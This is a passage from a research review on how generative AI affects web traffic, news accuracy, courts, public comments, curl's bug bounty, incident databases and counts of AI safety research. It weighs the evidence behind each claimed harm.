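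These losses can occur even when the overviews are accurate. Readers have more reason to stop at an accurate overview than at an obviously wrong one, so improving the answers could reduce traffic further. Participants were about as satisfied with search when the overviews were missing, which suggests little benefit to offset the losses. But a survey at the end of two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search, which add up across billions of searches.

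*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured the effect of Google's AI overviews on Wikipedia. It compared about half a million English articles with their German versions, and did the same with French. Most readers of those versions live in European countries where Google had not yet made overviews a standard part of search. After May 2024, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month.

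This is much smaller than the effect in the experiment, partly because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google didn't show an overview for every search. The data stop in December 2024, before overviews reached most of the world, so today's loss could be larger. The comparison's main weakness is that something else might have affected English readers, but not German or French ones, at the same time. Still, two separate comparisons with similar results and a randomized experiment are strong evidence that AI answers take readers away from their sources.

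The evidence that these sources are producing less as a result is more limited. Wikipedia sells no advertising, so its risk is losing readers who would have become editors or donors. Lyu and colleagues, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that articles resembling ChatGPT's answers lost more readers after the chatbot's launch than other articles did. They found weaker evidence that editing fell.

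Commercial publishers lose income directly. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers in which the median fall in traffic from Google Search was 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. It also cites the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for a 70% loss of advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D, which shut down after its traffic fell 90%. The survey has no comparison group. Publishers with dramatic losses are the most likely to talk to reporters, so these two cases don't show how many sites have failed after such a fall in traffic.

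Some sites may gain from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which Reddit communities received more comments, from more people, after exposure to the overviews, perhaps because the overviews link to Reddit so often. Publishers had similar fears about Google News, yet Spanish publishers lost traffic when it was unavailable in Spain. But Google News mostly sent readers on to an article, while AI Overviews are meant to answer the question themselves.

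### Programmers who stopped asking in public

The best evidence of lost contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that activity there fell by about 25% relative to comparison sites within six months of ChatGPT's launch. The comparison sites were similar ones in Russia and China, where few people could use ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where the early version was little help. Stack Overflow was already declining, so a simple before-and-after count would have overstated ChatGPT's effect. The remaining posts got about the same ratings as before, which suggests that the site lost good questions as well as trivial ones.

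A programmer who gets a correct answer in ten seconds is better off, but the answer stays in a private chat, where the next programmer can't find it by searching. This resembles Acemoglu and colleagues' theory of knowledge collapse, in which good advice removes people's reason to add to shared knowledge.

The drop in Stack Overflow questions isn't yet evidence of collapse. Many of the missing questions had probably already been answered somewhere, and today's models depend less on the site than the 2022 version of ChatGPT did because they can read a program's documentation and test their own code. Burtch and colleagues also found no comparable decline in Reddit's programming communities. People may keep contributing to sites they visit for company as well as answers.

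### How often AI gets the news wrong

A better model can fix errors but not lost traffic. The best-known audit of errors is *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union coordinated and the BBC led. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Gemini had the highest rate, 76%, mainly because of poor sourcing.

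The 45% covers several kinds of problem. In 31% of answers the sources were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. The word "misrepresent" in the title fits the 20% better than the 45%, because an answer with a missing link may still be correct. The graders worked for news organizations that compete with chatbots for an audience, although checking news is their job.

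The October 2025 results are also getting old, because they describe products that companies have since replaced. An earlier BBC audit had found significant issues in 51% of answers, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), so the products seem to have improved a little during 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures when it covered the broadcasters' July 2026 call for stricter rules.

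A more recent test found better results for AI, but it measured something different. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) examines how well three browsers summarize an article the user has open. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary. Accuracy ranged from about 77% in Chrome to 88% in Edge and was nearly the same for articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

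This doesn't contradict the broadcasters' audit, which graded whole answers. If each sentence has an 82.8% chance of being right and errors are independent, only 39% of five-sentence summaries would have no errors. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in bad summaries. Summarizing a page is also easier than finding the news. Repeating one test on each new generation of products would give clearer evidence. Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity that published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, has begun a series of reports based on its own benchmark.

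AI search can narrow what people see even when its answers are correct. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compares AI and traditional search results, using 2.8 million results from 2024 and 2025. The AI results were less varied in every category of information and referred to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones.

How much this matters depends on how many people get their news this way. Advanced Television quotes Reuters Institute figures showing that 10% of people in the institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news, up from the 7% that the broadcasters gave for the previous year. Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, reports a higher figure for Britain from a survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator.

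### The dispute over misinformation

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Their main argument was that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so a larger supply would change little. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, but most people see few of them because they get their news from mainstream sources and don't go looking for anything else. The small minority who do seek out false stories already had more than they could read. Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubted that more convincing fakes would matter much, since a crude fake is good enough for someone who wants to believe it.

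Evidence from the 2024 elections is largely consistent with this argument. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around major votes that year. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found that half had no deceptive intent and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta's figure covers only what its fact-checkers reviewed, and they might have missed clever fakes, but neither result shows the surge in AI misinformation that many people had forecast.

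Some later evidence supports the skeptics too. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news report showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. The growth of AI text on rarely visited sites also fits the skeptics' argument. In the Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet*, the head of the blogging platform Medium said that most of the detectable AI stories in its raw feeds on certain topics had no views.

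Chatbots may even help people spot foreign propaganda. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on such propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly corrected such falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

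But NewsGuard's own audit in August 2025 had found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year before, partly because they had begun searching the web and answering questions they used to decline. The two tests used different questions, so they don't show that chatbots improved by any particular amount. Demand for news also rises suddenly in a war, when real footage is scarce. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the three most viewed fake AI videos that BBC Verify found had over 100 million views between them, and people didn't have to seek out a fringe site to see them.

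The demand argument is strongest when people choose their sources. It is weaker for an AI summary that appears by default above a search about vaccines, because the person searching may want the truth rather than a conspiracy theory. Persuasion experiments have also shown that chatbots can change people's minds, though the participants were paid volunteers. The skeptics have the better record on elections so far, but that may not last, mainly because AI is becoming part of the mainstream sources their argument relies on.

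They also say little about structural harm, which can occur without anyone believing a false story. For example, a publisher can lose its readers to accurate AI summaries, and a court can fall behind when it receives too many honest filings.

### Invented cases and people without lawyers

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, now keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with material invented by AI. It held more than 500 cases by the end of 2025 and passed 1,000 in 2026. People representing themselves account for more than half of the cases.

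The database is good evidence that the problem is common and that the 2023 case did not stop it. It can't show what share of filings contain an invented citation, because it includes only those that a judge or an opponent noticed and a court wrote about. As judges learn to look for invented citations, the count could rise even if the true number stayed the same. Courts could catch many of these errors automatically by checking the citations in each new filing against a legal database.

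For about two decades, people without lawyers brought around 11% of civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) that the share had risen to nearly 17% in the 2025 fiscal year. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, and the rise is unlikely to be due to chance after such a long stable period. But the courts don't record who used AI, and easier electronic filing or new kinds of dispute could account for some of the rise.

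The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant who can use AI to write a coherent answer to an eviction notice gains a great deal, and so do customers if AI-written complaints are in fact more likely to win compensation.

The extra lawsuits burden clerks, judges and the other side. Suppose 1,000 people a year sue without a lawyer and 100 of them win, and that with chatbots, 1,500 sue and 140 win. The success rate falls from 10% to about 9%, which a court might take as a sign of more worthless cases, but 40 more people receive what the law owed them. The court also has 500 more cases to decide with the same number of judges, so everyone may wait longer, including people who would have won anyway. To judge the overall effect, researchers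 would need to know how many of these cases there are, how they end and how long they take.

### Comments and records requests

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that all seven of their mechanisms are already visible to varying degrees. For public consultations, the documented cases are few and mixed. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 of the 1,810 comments the government received on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. In a follow-up test, people did no better than chance at telling his comments from genuine ones. Weiss then told the officials and asked them to withdraw the comments. The experiment showed that the comment process could be abused, but because it relied on impersonation, it is not evidence about honest people who use AI to write.

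Floods of public comments also happened without generative AI. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A single college student sent 7.7 million of them under invented names, using ordinary software. Attributing a large docket to AI today therefore requires comparing it with earlier cases like this one.

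The evidence on records requests is weaker still. Recent reports come mostly from officials who suspect AI use because requests have become longer and more legalistic. An agency could learn more with little effort by asking requesters whether they used AI and comparing how long staff spend on requests written with and without it. Requesters might not answer honestly if they thought the agency would treat them worse, so it would have to keep the answers separate from its decisions on the requests.

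### A bug-reward program that stopped paying

Some organizations have already restricted a channel because of AI. One is the curl project, which maintains a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. In 2019 it began offering a bug bounty, a cash reward for reporting a security flaw. The bounty led to the discovery of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments at the end of January 2026 after a stream of worthless AI-generated reports.

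The share of reports to curl's small security team that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% before 2025 to less than 5% in 2025. The team went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to more than 20. Three or four people might each spend half an hour to several hours on one report, because a false report can look exactly like a serious one until someone checks the code.

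AI was only part of the cause. In mid-2025 Stenberg estimated that about 20% of reports were AI "slop", so most of the invalid ones came from something else, or at least didn't look like AI. Most of the slop was plainly wrong, which makes this a case of error and carelessness and only partly one of structural harm. The same technology could be very useful when used carefully. Later in 2025 a researcher using AI tools sent curl a long list of real defects, and the developers fixed dozens of them.

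People can still report flaws to curl, but they no longer get paid. A researcher with a salary from a security company loses little, but a self-taught student in a poorer country may lose both the money and a way into the profession, even if all her reports were sound. Everyone who relies on curl also loses something if people like her look for flaws elsewhere.

A refundable deposit might have let the project keep paying rewards. If each report required a $50 deposit, which the project returned for any honest attempt, someone who sent a hundred careless reports would risk losing $5,000. But $50 is a lot of money for some of the people the bounty helped most, and someone would have to decide which failed reports were honest. The project could instead accept reports only from people a trusted member has recommended. That would be free for newcomers, but it would favor those who already know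 a member.

### Strength of the evidence

The best measurements cover where AI text appears and how many readers still visit the sources behind an AI answer. Much less is known about whether losing those readers leads to less reporting, fewer reference articles or worse decisions by officials. The most widely reported cases, such as invented court citations, usually involve a model's mistake, but several of the best-measured effects occur without one.

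| Effect | Quality of the evidence | Does it require a model error? |
|---|---|---|
| More AI text on the web | Well measured, apart from some uncertainty about detectors | No |
| Fewer visits to websites after an AI answer | Well measured, including by a randomized experiment | No |
| Fewer posts on Stack Overflow | Well measured for the first six months | No |
| Publishers closing or losing most of their income | Individual cases | No |
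| Wrong or badly sourced news answers | Well measured for 2025 products, less so for current ones | Yes |
| Large election effects from AI misinformation | Little evidence so far | No, since deception is often deliberate |
| Invented citations in court | Many documented cases, but an unknown total | Yes |
| More cases from people without lawyers | The rise is measured, but AI's share of it is uncertain | No |
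| Floods of comments and records requests | Mostly anecdotes and officials' impressions | No |
| Closed or restricted channels | Individual cases | In curl's case, mostly yes |

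## What incident records, research counts and surveys show

The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository are public collections of reported AI harms. People submit cases, and reviewers check them by hand. The collections show what people already treat as AI harm, much as conference papers show what researchers treat as safety work.

### Reported harms

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents, drawn from the two collections, in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers recorded up to two harms for each incident, who suffered them and what had failed. If a report didn't make clear whether anyone was harmed, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down, they coded the case as if this had been the wrong choice.

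They sorted the harms into 41 types. These are the three most common types that bear on identity, politics or belief, followed by the five closest to structural harm:

| Harm | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 |
| Political manipulation or interference | 95 |
| Spreading misconceptions or false beliefs | 68 |
| Overburdening ecosystems | 26 |
| Loss of creativity or critical thinking | 19 |
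| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 10 |
| Erosion of trust in public information | 6 |
| Loss of trust in institutions | 4 |

The counts for the last five types add up to 65, so at most 13% of the incidents involve any of them. Malicious use appears in 198, or about 40%.

The agency flooded with chatbot-drafted comments best fits "overburdening ecosystems", a type Li and colleagues added because they hadn't found it in earlier lists of AI harms. It covers AI content that fills a space meant for human work. For example, several magazines closed their online submission forms after poor AI-written stories overwhelmed their editors.

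Most of the 499 incidents harmed people or groups who, like the flooded agency, weren't using the AI system. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite. Li and colleagues think the results differ because the earlier analysis covered all kinds of AI. That is plausible, but Velázquez and colleagues also had language models classify the incidents, so the change in method may explain some of the difference in results.

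The coding scheme requires coders to record what failed in each incident, so it fits poorly when harm occurs without a technical failure. For honest letters written to an agency with a chatbot, the closest option is "undisclosed or unwelcome use", which means using AI where others expected human expertise, labor or creativity. Choosing it would imply that the letter writers did something wrong, even if the agency had no rule against chatbots.

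### Why slow damage rarely becomes an incident

Both collections define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden. Li and colleagues warn that harms building up over months or years are therefore unlikely to appear in either. They also chose not to guess which incidents might be early signs of such harms.

An incident database would probably include the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, which had a date, a victim of impersonation and thousands of recipients. It would probably not include a gradual decline in how well an agency's staff identify important objections. Suppose they find 95 of every 100 this year but only 80 in ten years. That damage has no date, and the people whose objections the staff overlooked don't know it.

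Gradual harm can enter incident records when an institution reacts to it. When a magazine closes submissions or a software project stops paying for bug reports, journalists have a specific event to report. The law requires American agencies to keep accepting public comments, so a flood of them may never produce such an event.

Publicity also distorts the counts. Li and colleagues expect people to overreport sensational and familiar harms such as deepfakes. They expect too few reports of AI use that people hide because their work or school forbids it, and of problems that companies find in their own testing. The table therefore doesn't show that impersonation is four times as common as overburdened ecosystems.

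The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a wider definition. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
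- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is the same except that it "could plausibly lead to" the harm.

This definition doesn't require a malfunction, a bad actor or a single date. Perset and Aranda classify harm to democratic processes as harm to critical infrastructure in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and as harm to communities elsewhere. If an agency misreads a public consultation, that could count as harm to communities. The flood of comments might count only as a hazard until someone shows that officials missed an important one.

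Perset and Aranda also say that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. This doesn't help much with the flooded agency, because even a small incident involves some harm, while a single honest letter is harmless. The phrase "series of events" is more useful, since thousands of harmless letters could form a single series that harms a community.

The way people collect cases is therefore a bigger obstacle than the definition. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the organization's AI Incidents Monitor gathers incidents in real time from public sources, so it would miss an agency's declining ability to find good comments if nobody had published anything about it. Regular measurements would work better. If an agency repeated the test with planted comments every year and published the results, they would reveal a decline even if no single year looked alarming.

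### What safety researchers publish

Counts of research papers can test the claim that AI safety follows the catastrophic definition in practice. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research on November 1, 2023. They looked for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", then added others by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers.

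Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight groups by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training examples or corrupted images that make a classifier fail. Other groups dealt with adversarial attacks, poor monitoring and agents that take dangerous actions while learning. The smallest group, on undesirable behavior, included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technology reliable, and that the field should welcome people with different motives.

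The review's method favored this result. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, although the review kept only those that cited the need for safe AI as a motivation. It acknowledges that it included few preprints and left out online forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss existential risk at length.

The review is better evidence against the catastrophic definition than for the broad one, partly because none of the eight types is about damage to institutions or public knowledge. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose lessons applied to only one narrow area, which might have ruled out a study of chatbots and public comments.

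*Whose Safety?*, from November 2026, covers more recent work and mainly examines whether AI research addresses racism against Black people. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based only on titles and abstracts. The models classified 2,182 papers as mainly about safety and 4,226 as mainly about ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

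The study deliberately defines safety narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable AI. It puts work on making image classifiers robust in a separate class, so much of the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review would not count as safety here. Two careful counts can therefore lead to quite different descriptions of the field, depending on the definition of safety chosen at the start.

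Even under this narrow definition, few papers are directly about catastrophe. Interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling untrusted AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

The study assigned each paper one main subject, so the 28 would not include an interpretability paper even if its author hoped to detect a model covertly working against its developer. The count also excludes workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, which may contain more work on catastrophic risk.

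Most safety papers describe harm in terms of the model. Their abstracts use words such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak" (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions), while ethics abstracts use words such as "bias" and "groups". About 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements. Only about 1% study people, and even fewer use evidence from deployed systems, so this research would rarely detect a structural harm.

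Harm to people or social groups is mentioned in 11.3% of the safety abstracts and 77.8% of the ethics abstracts. Some of this gap comes from the coding rules, which didn't count abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risks, such as human extinction, or "harmful content" in general.

Several papers found that safety measures meant to detect or remove toxic language harmed speakers of African American English, but they described this harm as a matter of ethics rather than safety. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Researchers evidently sort harms partly by whom they affect, which helps explain why people can agree that a harm is real but disagree about whether it belongs to AI safety.

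Ethics papers rarely focus on structural harm either. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, only 187 are mainly about misinformation and public discourse, and 25 are about AI in the public sector. A researcher who moved a study of public comments from "safety" to "ethics" would find little similar work at these conferences. Law and political science journals may publish more, but the count doesn't cover them.

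Together, the two counts make it hard to argue that most published safety research is about catastrophe. They support Harding and Kirk-Giannini's observation that researchers in the field mostly experiment on existing models. The counts don't show why researchers do this work, so a defender of the catastrophic definition can still say that the work's purpose is to prepare for more dangerous systems.

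The catastrophic definition also influences company policies more than it influences published papers. *Whose Safety?* mentions only two exceptions to the usual focus on catastrophic harm in developers' frontier safety frameworks: Nvidia includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere includes "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", such as discriminatory outcomes. Cohere's wording could plausibly cover structural harm, though discrimination is a different problem from an overwhelmed agency.

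These counts show how researchers use the term "AI safety" but don't establish how they should use it. If no safety paper studied public consultations, the subject might lie outside the field, or researchers might be neglecting it. Choosing between these explanations requires an argument about what the definition is for.

### What the public notices

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 960 people in the United States by the same team as the incident study. Participants took part through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies, almost all in August 2025. Each read one of 24 short scenarios, most of them about an imaginary chatbot called Waso.

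Half the groups read only how someone was using the chatbot, and the researchers asked them what could "go wrong involving GenAI in a scenario like this". The other groups also read about a failure and said how likely "this hypothetical scenario or something similar is to happen in the real world". Everyone then described a possible consequence and said who should deal with the potential harms of generative AI.

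When people had to imagine a failure themselves, 27.8% of answers mentioned poor output and 26.7% mentioned invented or false information. Few mentioned malicious use or how developers collect data. Li and colleagues think people notice the failures they experience directly. The wording probably contributed too, because a question about what could "go wrong" prompts people to describe a fault. They have little reason to mention thousands of accurate letters that together leave officials less informed.

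In a scenario close to the comment case, a newspaper asks for opinion pieces based on the author's own experience and receives submissions that contain AI-generated text. Unlike the people writing to the agency, who follow its rules, these writers ignore the newspaper's instructions.

Answers to a separate question about AI's overall impact were broader: 12.8% mentioned job losses, 11.6% environmental damage, and 10.4% a loss of creativity or critical thinking. Another 42.9% expressed only positive views.

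The sample limits how well these figures represent the country. About 85% of the participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey, perhaps because the invitation mentioned generative AI. Also, only about 20 participants read each version of a scenario. If five of them gave the same answer, the true share among similar people could plausibly be from 11% to 47%.

How a survey presents risks can also change its results. Participants generally thought the risks they described were likely, whereas Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people considered most chatbot risks unlikely, except misinformation and unhelpful answers. Li and colleagues suggest that a concrete story makes a risk easier to imagine. Participants also described the risks themselves, so they may have named only those they already found believable.

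Surveys that ask more directly about information or institutions measure different things. Dolezal and colleagues recorded people's impressions of falsehood online, the Imagining the Digital Future Center recorded experts' priorities, and the survey of early-career mathematicians recorded career plans, which come closest to direct evidence of harm.

Li and colleagues asked about risks and harms, not about the meaning of "AI safety". A better survey of what people mean by the term would describe the flooded agency and ask separately whether anyone was harmed, whether AI contributed to the harm, and whether preventing it was a job for AI safety researchers. Someone might answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third. A majority either way would help officials avoid misunderstandings when they use the term, but funders still wouldn't know which definition would prevent more harm.

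Of the participants, 48.9% named governments and regulators as responsible, 46.7% named AI companies, and 11.6% named users. Nearly 30% wanted several groups to share responsibility. Participants often saw governments as a way to hold AI companies to account. In the comment case, however, the agency would also have to change its own procedures.
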